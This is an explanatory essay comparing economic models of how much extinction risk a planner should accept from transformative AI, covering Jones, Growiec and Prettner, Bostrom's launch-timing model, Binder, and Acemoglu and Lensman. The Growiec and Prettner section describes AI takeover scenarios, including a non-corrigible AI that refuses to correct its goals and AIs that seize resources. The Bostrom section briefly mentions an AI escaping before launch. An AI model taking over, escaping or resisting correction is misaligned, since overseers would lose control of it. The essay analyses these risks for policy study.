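Jones holds the birth rate constant at b. If births and deaths balance without the AI, halving mortality makes the population grow by 0.5% a year forever, doubling every 139 years. In the low-discounting case, half the welfare the planner expects from the AI comes from people living more than about 1,400 years from now, by which time the population would be around a thousand times today's. The 91% mostly reflects the value of those people.

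He sees the objection and offers a simpler case to show that endless population growth isn't essential. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and each gets u(c) a year. With no discounting at all, expected welfare is

W = (1 − δ)·N·LE·u(c)

Doubling LE doubles the total, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. In this example, the population stops growing once the longer-lived generations have filled the age groups, but it ends up twice as large. If people who live twice as long instead have half as many children per year of life, N falls by half, W is the same as before, and the planner shouldn't accept any risk for the longer lives.

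The same thing happens in the main model, where mortality affects total welfare only through the size of the population. If births fall by as much as deaths, R doesn't change, and the cutoff for γ = 2 drops from 29.0% back to 4.9%. On the total view, one person who lives to 200 counts the same as two people who live to 100, one after the other, so longer lives add value only if they increase the number of people alive.

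Most people who hope for a cure for cancer want it so that they themselves can go on living. A person-affecting view captures this by counting only people alive now, so new births add nothing and b is zero. With a discount rate ρ of 1%, ρ − b is still 1%, and every number in Jones's baseline table stays the same. With no discounting, the planner accepts an extinction risk of about 52% for γ = 2, since everyone alive would accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for twice as many years. Under this view, the cutoff can reach 91% only if people care more about their distant future than about the present.

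The alternatives compare as follows for γ = 2, when the AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality:

| Who counts | What happens to births | Discounting | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, now and later | Birth rate stays the same | ρ − b = 1% | 29% |
| Everyone, now and later | Births fall as much as deaths | R stays at 2% | 4.9% |
| Everyone, now and later | Birth rate stays the same | ρ − b = −0.45% | 91% |
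| Only people alive now | Irrelevant | ρ = 1% | 29% |
| Only people alive now | Irrelevant | ρ = 0 | 52% |

Jones later changed the model, and it no longer produces the 91% figure. Houlden, writing in April 2024, describes a version with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and one that the planner applies to the lives of later generations. The planner can then give full weight to people born in a thousand years while respecting each person's preference for having good things sooner. If individuals discount their own lives at 1% a year, a life at the ceiling is worth 50 years of wellbeing when mortality is 1%, and 66.7 when it is 0.5%. Provided the AI doesn't change how many people are born, the ratio between these values is the same for every generation, so even an infinitely patient planner accepts at most a 25% risk of extinction.

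The later figures for income are lower too. Slides by Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarise the published article as allowing a 33% risk with log utility and 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, whereas the working paper had 4.9% at γ = 2. For halved mortality, the slides give 25% even at γ = 3, if the social discount rate falls to zero. So the result that has held across versions is a cutoff of about 25% for doubling everyone's lifespan.

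### Letting the AI change the population

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thought it odd that an AI could double lifespans and deliver infinite growth without affecting how many children people have. The AI might also create new minds, such as digital copies of human brains, or have welfare that counts in its own right. The post therefore replaces b − m with a single population growth rate n, which the AI can change. This shows that the planner in Jones's formula values extra people equally whether they come from fewer deaths or more births.

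The required chance of survival then falls in a straight line as population growth under AI rises. With fast enough growth, the formula gives impossible permitted risks of more than 100%, because total welfare is infinite once the population grows faster than the planner discounts, and the formula no longer applies. harsimony also worried about a society that uses such a rule repeatedly. Even at Jones's 29%, a society that took the full permitted risk three times would have only a 36% chance of surviving.

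To make the planner more cautious, the post applies diminishing returns to the number of people as well as to consumption. One version uses the logarithm of population, by analogy with the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth and so avoids going broke. Another uses a curve with a ceiling, like bounded utility. If the AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the results are:

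| Model | Accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original, with halved mortality | 30% |
| Population growth can change | 52% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% |
| Bounded value of population | 8% |

The 52% seems to conflict with harsimony's statement elsewhere in the post that growth of 2% already brings the required chance of survival to "basically zero". The two figures must come from different settings.

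A more serious problem with the 36% figure is that harsimony sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that adding a constant to utility changes nothing. That is true for most choices, but not when extinction is a possible outcome. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value assigned to extinction, so today's world counts as no better than an empty one and all the value lies in future population growth. This makes a gamble that doubles that growth look good. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 3% and a singularity, the shortcut gives a cutoff of 53%. Starting from 8 billion people, whose logarithm is about 23, gives 9.8%. Income gains alone would justify a risk of 8.5%, so faster population growth raises the acceptable risk by about one percentage point.

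The bounded version doesn't have this problem because harsimony kept today's population in it. At that size, extra people add so little value that the cutoff stays at 8% however fast the population grows. For a planner who thinks another billion people would add almost nothing to the value of the world, the benefit is roughly the income gain, which is too small to justify the large risks that seemed acceptable in exchange for longer lives.

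harsimony also says the logarithmic version reproduces Jones's result that societies with lower discount rates take on more risk. A reader who commented on the original post of *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* found this puzzling and asked for an intuitive explanation. It is only half of what Jones found. A patient planner takes more risk when the AI adds people or years of life, because those gains go on accumulating for as long as humanity lasts. If the AI only makes people richer, the patient planner takes less.

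## Why another model tolerates far less risk: Growiec and Prettner

Jones's second model allows a one-time extinction risk of a few percent in exchange for higher income alone when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner also use bounded utility, but at the same γ their planner accepts only about 0.001%, several thousand times less.

### From takeover to abundance or extinction

Growiec and Prettner start from transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They arrange the possible futures as a tree with four probabilities. Such an AI arrives within some chosen period with probability p₁. It then takes over with probability p₂, which means that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the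 AI is non-corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its goals when new facts show them to be wrong. The chance of extinction, or of permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four set at 50%, p(doom) is 19%.

Three of the model's branches end well. If transformative AI never arrives, growth continues much as before. If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is somewhat faster. Only a takeover by an AI that has good goals and can correct them leads to what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia.

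Growiec and Prettner tie explosive growth to the machines' takeover because slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. Once machines do everything, output can grow as fast as people and machines can build more computers and robots, and computing has historically grown 20 to 30% a year. So the planner can't have fast growth without the danger. If people could stay in charge and still get most of the growth, the dilemma would largely disappear.

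Growiec and Prettner describe five ways for a takeover to go wrong:

- The AI doesn't care about people and takes the energy and materials they need.
- It pursues too narrow a stand-in for human consumption.
- It pursues too wide a stand-in.
- It has good goals but ignores side effects that build up as the economy grows, such as pollution or the loss of any purpose in people's lives.
- It stops working after people have forgotten how to run the machines that feed them, which might or might not kill everyone.

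Even an AI that cares about human welfare would need a rule for combining different people's welfare. An AI that maximised total wellbeing might fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living, and one that maximised average wellbeing might keep the population very small. The calculations leave these problems out and treat cornucopia as simply good.

### One-time risks

The planner maximises

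W = ∫ e^(−ρt)·u(C_t)·M_t dt, with u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

where M_t is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t. C is consumption divided by the minimum a person needs to survive. Someone living exactly at subsistence therefore has C = 1 and zero utility, the same as being dead.

Without a takeover, AI poses no risk and consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever, compared with 5 to 40% a year with a takeover. In the simplest case, the danger is a one-time risk of extinction at the moment of takeover, as in Jones's second model. The cutoffs below for γ = 1 and γ = 2 come from a February talk by Growiec (2026) in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and those for γ = 1.5 follow from the same equations.

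| AI growth | Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 39.7% | 0.17% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 3% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 1% | 69.3% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 30% | 3% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 30% | 5% | 33.7% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

With log utility, a patient planner accepts more risk, even though the AI brings only higher income. Each year of fast growth adds as much wellbeing as the last, without limit, so most of the gain lies in the far future. With bounded utility, further growth soon adds little wellbeing, and at 30% growth a very patient planner accepts less risk. Growiec and Prettner also try γ = 0.7. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, welfare under AI is then infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

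The newsletter Faster, Please! reported that, if people are as risk-averse as research suggests, the acceptable risk is less than 1 in 100,000. That roughly matches the model's earlier baseline (γ = 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth), which gives a figure slightly above 1 in 100,000. In their April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner lowered the baseline γ to 1.5, and the acceptable risk is now 0.28%, or about 1 in 360, over 200 times higher. They call both values of γ realistic, so the newsletter's figure is a poor summary of the model's results.

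The model may also understate welfare on the no-takeover path. In the tree, an AI that people control raises growth, but the welfare comparison still uses the historical rate of 1.75%. If controlled AI raised growth to 5%, the baseline cutoff would fall from 0.28% to 0.17%.

### Delayed and continuing risks

With log utility and the baseline growth and discount rates, the planner would choose the AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it was at least 42 years away. The minimum rises to 196 years with γ = 1.5 and 379 years with γ = 2. The 3% discount rate makes these choices possible, because a year of life 42 years from now counts for 28% as much as one today.

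It also explains the result for an AI whose goals go wrong after 50 years. A loss that far off has 22% of the weight of an immediate one, so the planner at γ = 1.5 accepts a 1.2% chance of it, compared with at most 0.28% for an immediate loss.

Growiec and Prettner treat a constant annual risk only as a background danger, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, that is the same with or without AI. An annual risk m then raises the effective discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. If the AI itself caused the constant risk and yearly wellbeing were steady, then by the same arithmetic a permanent annual risk m would do as much damage as a one-time risk of m/(ρ + m). At a 3% discount rate, a 1% annual risk would be as bad as a one-time risk of 25%.

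For risks that mount as the economy grows, they make the annual risk proportional to the logarithm of consumption:

m(t) = ε·log C(t)

Exponential growth then raises the annual risk by a fixed amount each year, and extinction is eventually certain. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts ε up to 0.00087, which means a risk of about 0.9% in the first year and 2.2% a year after half a century. With γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner should never develop the AI. That is too strong, because their table shows only that the acceptable ε is too small for their numerical method to find. A direct approximation gives an ε of about 0.000004, which means a risk that starts at 0.004% a year.

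The fourth form has a ceiling, m̄, that the annual risk approaches as consumption grows:

m(t) = m̄·(1 − e^(−ζ(C(t)−1)))

With their choice of ζ = 0.00005, the risk starts at about 90% of its ceiling and passes 99% within three years at 30% growth, so it is almost constant. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable m̄ is 1.7% a year with log utility, 0.009% with γ = 1.5 and 0.00004% with γ = 2.

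### What the planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner then assume that nobody can stop AI development. They ask what share of consumption a planner would give up, every year for ever, to turn a risky AI into certain cornucopia. They report figures only for log utility, because with higher γ the planner would give up nearly everything. These are the shares:

| Risk removed | 10% growth, ρ = 3% | 30% growth, ρ = 1% | 30% growth, ρ = 3% | 30% growth, ρ = 5% |
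|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 70% | almost 100% | 92% | 27% |
| 10% at takeover | 76% | 98% | 87.5% | 81% |
| 10% at takeover, then 10% after 50 years | 83% | 99.9% | 94% | 85% |
| 1% at takeover, then 1% after 50 years | 17% | 52% | 25% | 18% |
| Annual risk with a ceiling of 0.0001% | 0.5% | 7% | 1% | 0.4% |

The newsletter's second claim, that people much less worried about risk would still sacrifice over 90% of consumption, is therefore true in some cases. At the baseline growth and discount rates, it holds when extinction is certain in a century and for the double 10% risk, but for a single 10% risk the sacrifice is just short of 90%.

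With log utility, losing a share s of consumption lowers wellbeing by −log(1 − s) in every year. A 10% chance of extinction costs a tenth of average discounted wellbeing, which is

0.1 · (log C₀ + g/ρ) = 0.1 · (10.76 + 10) = 2.08

where C₀ is consumption today. The planner pays until −log(1 − s) equals 2.08, so s is 87.5%. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the risky outcome from welfare without AI, but the figures in its table compare it with cornucopia.)

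An 87.5% cut in consumption would be unbearable in the first year, but at 30% growth, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years and keep rising. The planner is mostly giving up part of a very large future income. A government setting this year's budget for safety research has no such income to draw on.

Growiec and Prettner compare these shares with an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that the underinvestment is colossal. They seem right that spending is too low even if the risks are small, since a planner facing a 1% risk at takeover and 1% later would pay at least 12% of consumption at every growth and discount rate in their table. But that is what the planner would pay to remove the danger completely. How much a society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the danger, which Jones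 takes up in his later work on spending.

### One number explains the gap

Both papers set the utility of death at zero, but only Jones chooses ū to match what Americans pay for safety, which makes v equal to 6. His later paper, *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk*, also starts from the American VSL. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant to adjust. They set utility to zero at subsistence, so the value of life depends on γ and on how far today's consumption is above subsistence.

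Their cutoffs for log utility fit a C₀ of about 47,000. That is close to average US consumption in dollars a year, so the subsistence level appears to be one dollar a year. A year of life, v, is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 432 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2. Over 40 remaining years, this makes the VSL roughly $20 million, $800 million and $88 billion, respectively. With a VSL of $88 billion, avoiding a one in a million risk of death would be worth $88,000, compared with about $10 in US policy.

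For γ = 2, both calibrations fit in one equation. Measure consumption relative to today's level, so that u(c) = (v + 1) − 1/c. The cutoff for a one-time risk is

δ* = [1/(ρ + g₀) − 1/(ρ + g)] / [(v + 1)/ρ − 1/(ρ + g)]

where g₀ is growth without the AI. Putting in a 3% discount rate and growth of 1.75% and 30% gives

δ* = 18.02 / (33.33·(v + 1) − 3.03)

With v = 47,000 the cutoff is 0.00115%, as in Growiec and Prettner. With v = 6 it is 7.8%. The same replacement at other values of γ gives:

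| γ | v in Growiec and Prettner | Their cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

The discount rate explains very little of the difference. With v at 6 and γ at 2, lowering the rate from 3% to the 2% in Jones's baseline reduces the cutoff only from 7.8% to 6.8%. Keeping the rate at 3% but lowering AI growth from 30% to 10% reduces the cutoff to 5.9%. Repetition isn't the reason either, since these are all one-time risks. If the AI instead brought the same risk every year forever, the planner with γ = 2 would accept 0.25% a year at v = 6, but only about 0.00003% a year at Growiec and Prettner's value of life.

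Raising the subsistence level from one dollar to a more realistic $500 a year would close much of the gap, because the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise about 500 times, to about 0.6%. Jones's zero point, about $5,700 a year, is by contrast too high for the world's poor. With γ = 2, this utility function can't match American spending on safety and also make life worth living at $500 a year. For a decision about raising American incomes, though, matching what Americans pay for safety matters more. Growiec and Prettner's result that bounded utility makes planners cautious is sound, but their cutoffs for γ above 1 come from an implausible value of life.

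Growiec and Prettner's willingness-to-pay results are much more robust. With v = 6, a planner would give up 80% of consumption to remove a 10% risk under log utility, 91% with γ = 1.5 and 88% with γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, the benefit that raised Jones's cutoffs most. They say that AI might reduce the background risk of extinction, and treat this as equivalent to Jones's case in which AI cures diseases. They set it aside because humanity would probably survive natural disasters for at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear or biological weapons for perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as long. But ordinary mortality in Jones's model is 1% a year, far above any of those risks. Suppose 1 percentage point of their 3% discount rate is ordinary mortality, AI halves it, and births stay the same. Longer lives alone would then justify a one-time extinction risk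 of about 17%, even if a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption.

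## Life expectancy as the measure: Bostrom's model of when to launch

In Jones's second model, longer lives justified much larger risks than higher incomes did. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out income and counts years of life. It concludes that people alive today might gain from launching superintelligence early, even if the launch had a high chance of killing them all. This shocked some readers because Bostrom, a philosopher, is best known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a top priority.

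Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the working paper and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The patient might also do well to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play stays safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

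### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

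With a probability of failure x, launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

Bostrom considers a case in which the underlying processes of ageing continue and superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. People would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, this cutoff rises to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

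The 97% is the risk at which launching neither raises nor lowers average lifespan. At that risk, people would almost certainly die at once, and only the 3% chance of living 1,400 years keeps the average at 40 years. When a critic took the figure as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that it was only a statement about life expectancy. The calculation compares launching only with never launching, so it also doesn't show that launching now is better than launching in ten years. The 33% has the same limits, and the gap between the two figures shows how much the 97% depends on medicine ending ageing.

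In the PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the web version he calls it "plausible".

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk of failure starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. If the planner launches at time t, a living person can expect this many more years:

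E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 50%. If the planner waits a year, 2.5% of people die, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years. The average loss is 17.5 years per person, minus the one year people live while waiting. If safety work reduces the risk by 1% of its current level each year, waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, which gains only 7 years per person, so the planner should launch now. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, waiting gains about 70 years per person, so the planner should wait.

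This table gives Bostrom's best delays, with the launch threshold p* worked out from his formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
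| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the web version prints 14.3 years, the same as the cell beside it. The formula gives 31.4.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in risk, unless the risk is enormous. When it is very fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it within a year or two. Delays are longest between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

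If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the rule is to wait just under nine years and then launch, when the risk is still 32%.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so deaths in the next few years are about a third of what he assumes. With a mortality rate of 0.8% in his rule, a planner who faces a 20% risk falling by 10% a year should wait around 11 years, until the risk reaches about 6%, instead of eight months. The wait is somewhat shorter once the ageing of today's population is included. This is a serious weakness because his main result is that the best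 delays are usually short.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Discounting reduces the value of the centuries after a successful launch but barely changes the weight of a death this year. At a discount rate of 3%, the highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%, and the best delay before launching becomes longer.

A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. Bostrom first assumes that life becomes twice as good, then adds the assumption that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. He represents this loss with a curvature parameter of 0.26, taken from estimates in health economics. The parameter applies to amounts of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's γ, which applies to consumption.

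Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

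Assuming an even better life after the launch has a limited effect on when to launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at once when the risk is above 34%. When the life to be gained is that good, what matters is the chance of reaching it, and a short wait improves that chance.

Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year and no change in quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient planner wants the better life sooner.

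The curvature of 0.26 is mild. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. A planner with this curvature would also refuse it, but would accept a 40% chance of death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. If most people would refuse that gamble too, the delays in the last row are too short.

Jones's formula isolates the effect of the discount rate. This example uses his singularity case with γ = 2 and mortality of 1% a year without AI, but substitutes Bostrom's 0.07% for mortality after the launch. With a net discount rate (ρ − b) of 1%, R is 2% without AI and 1.07% with it. Total welfare is 325 without AI and 7/0.0107 = 654 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/654, or 50%. With no net discounting, the totals are 667 and 10,000, and the cutoff is 93%.

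At the 1% rate, the cutoff would be only 54% even if nobody ever died after the launch. A planner using that rate gives almost no weight to the distant future, so it makes little difference whether people would live for 1,400 years or forever. Bostrom's very high cutoffs require a planner who values a year of life in the distant future about as much as one now.

### A fast approach and a short pause

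In the models above, safety research progresses at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could run that system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his examples the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

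Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If today's risk is 20%, the planner should pause for nine months once the system is ready. The pause lengthens to 1.3 years if today's risk is 50% and to five years if the risk is 95%.

The lengths of these pauses depend largely on the assumed windfall. Many entries in Bostrom's table are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which the model assumes progress slows. Nobody knows how long a real windfall would last, so a government can't use these numbers to decide how long to pause. In the 50% case, the planner launches with a 20% risk remaining.

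If the planner can also speed up development, it is often best to do so. When the system is ten years away and today's risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to build it at once, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The case for hurrying and then pausing depends on the pause happening. With a starting risk of 50%, the 1.3-year pause brings the risk down to 26%, but a developer who hurried and then felt unable to stop would launch at 50%. The equations also assume that the AI can't harm anyone while researchers study it. If it could escape before the launch, hurrying would also bring that danger sooner.

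Mortality may change during the pause. Bostrom thinks nearly finished systems are more likely to raise it than to lower it at first, since they could help people make bioweapons or start wars, while new medicines need long trials. Higher mortality would favour a shorter pause, while effective treatments for ageing would favour a longer one. If mortality had dropped to 0.07% before the launch, the pause in the 95% case would grow from 5 to 13.6 years, or to 29 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%.

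The planner can also decide how long to pause as test results come in, instead of in advance. Bostrom models a planner who thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. With the system five years away, as before, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because the planner can launch sooner if the system keeps passing. Testing raises the planner's expected utility in both cases, but only by 1 to 3%.

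Governments cannot directly set the launch date, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or require a powerful enforcement system that governments then abuse.

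Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to do safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which limits how much such a pause could improve safety. An international ban could last longer, but with a greater danger of becoming permanent. As a middle option, he suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

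### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic rule implies that someone with ten years left to live should wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. An earlier launch also suits people who are poor or in pain, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

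Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick can't wait for better odds. He says people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their younger average age. He doesn't give figures for the best delay in this case.

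The argument would reverse if a person's life were complete at around 70. The young would then be the worst off, since a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan and a successful one would add little. Bostrom rejects this view because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to remove. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

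### When future people count

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already studied the best time to launch, but weighed the danger from AI against other threats to humanity, such as bioweapons, which a superintelligence might help prevent. If those threats have a yearly chance h of ending humanity, the planner wants the best chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch succeeds. With the same falling risk as in Bostrom's model, the rule becomes

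p* = h/(h + r)

Here the yearly chance of extinction, h, replaces the yearly chance that a person dies, and it is presumably far smaller. If h is 0.1% and safety work reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, the planner launches once the risk is down to 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. With the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's planner would launch after eight months.

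Binder also describes how sharing a safety technique can make extinction more likely, even though it makes the AI safer. Suppose a selfish developer would launch at any risk below 19%, and a technique that everyone can use cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. The developer now launches, although humanity would have done better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

In Houlden's model of a six-month pause, the harm from waiting was lost growth rather than deaths, and welfare changed by a few percent at most. Timing matters much more for Bostrom's planner, because each year of delay deprives some people of 1,400 years of life.

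Bostrom once reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that on an impersonal view even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If a good future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about that length. The two papers don't contradict each other, since they differ on whose lives count, but someone who reads only the newer one could miss how much its conclusion depends on that choice.

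Even a small concern for future people favors a later launch. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at the best time for people alive today gives them 1,121 expected years of life each, with a 19% risk of extinction. Waiting five years gives them 1,094, a loss of 2.4%, and lowers the risk to 12%. If they were willing to give up 10% of their expected years, they could wait about 11 years and lower the risk to 6%.

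### What the critics say

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, says in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the focus on living people lets Bostrom argue for a rushed launch and then disown the advice as merely the result of a calculation. Other critics point out that living people want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue, so a model of their interests should include those wishes.

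Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it could form part of a more complicated ethical position and is worth studying separately. He also argues that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. That is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. In the paper, he does consider that old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel. As Häggström notes, this covers only relatives who are already alive.

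Consent is a harder problem. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a developer who launches a superintelligence risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of death in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, though it says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

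Another critic objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on values that a count of expected life-years leaves out, so they support the critic's view that the count can't settle the decision alone.

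The model also allows only two outcomes, a very long life or a quick death. Bostrom notes that an AI with bad goals might leave some people alive, and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of creating one. Some critics expect the survivors of a bad launch to live under permanent domination, which could be worse than dying. If so, the possibility of survivors would be a reason to tolerate less risk.

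The assumed timing of the medical gains also matters a great deal if the future is discounted. Bostrom, like Jones, assumes that mortality falls on the day of a successful launch. If it fell 20 years later, the 97% cutoff without discounting would hardly change, but the cutoff at a 3% discount rate would drop from 44% to 21%.

People might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. If ordinary research were certain to cut mortality to 0.07% in 40 years, the cutoff for launching now rather than never would drop from 97% to 61%, even with no discounting. Critics complain that Bostrom tests what would happen after such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely one is. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay, but says it has been slow so far.

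## Slow adoption while learning about harm: Acemoglu and Lensman

Bostrom's planner waits because safety research makes the launch less dangerous. A planner may also want to wait when nobody can make the technology safer, because people might learn in the meantime whether it is dangerous. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their planner can let some parts of the economy adopt a new technology while others keep the old one.

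### When a sector should switch

Each sector of the economy, such as banking or education, uses either the old technology or the new one, and output grows faster with the new one. But the new technology might turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage each year, and some can't return to the old technology. For example, schools may be unable to drop language models once pupils rely on them, even if pupils learn less. The more capable the technology is, the more damage its misuse does.

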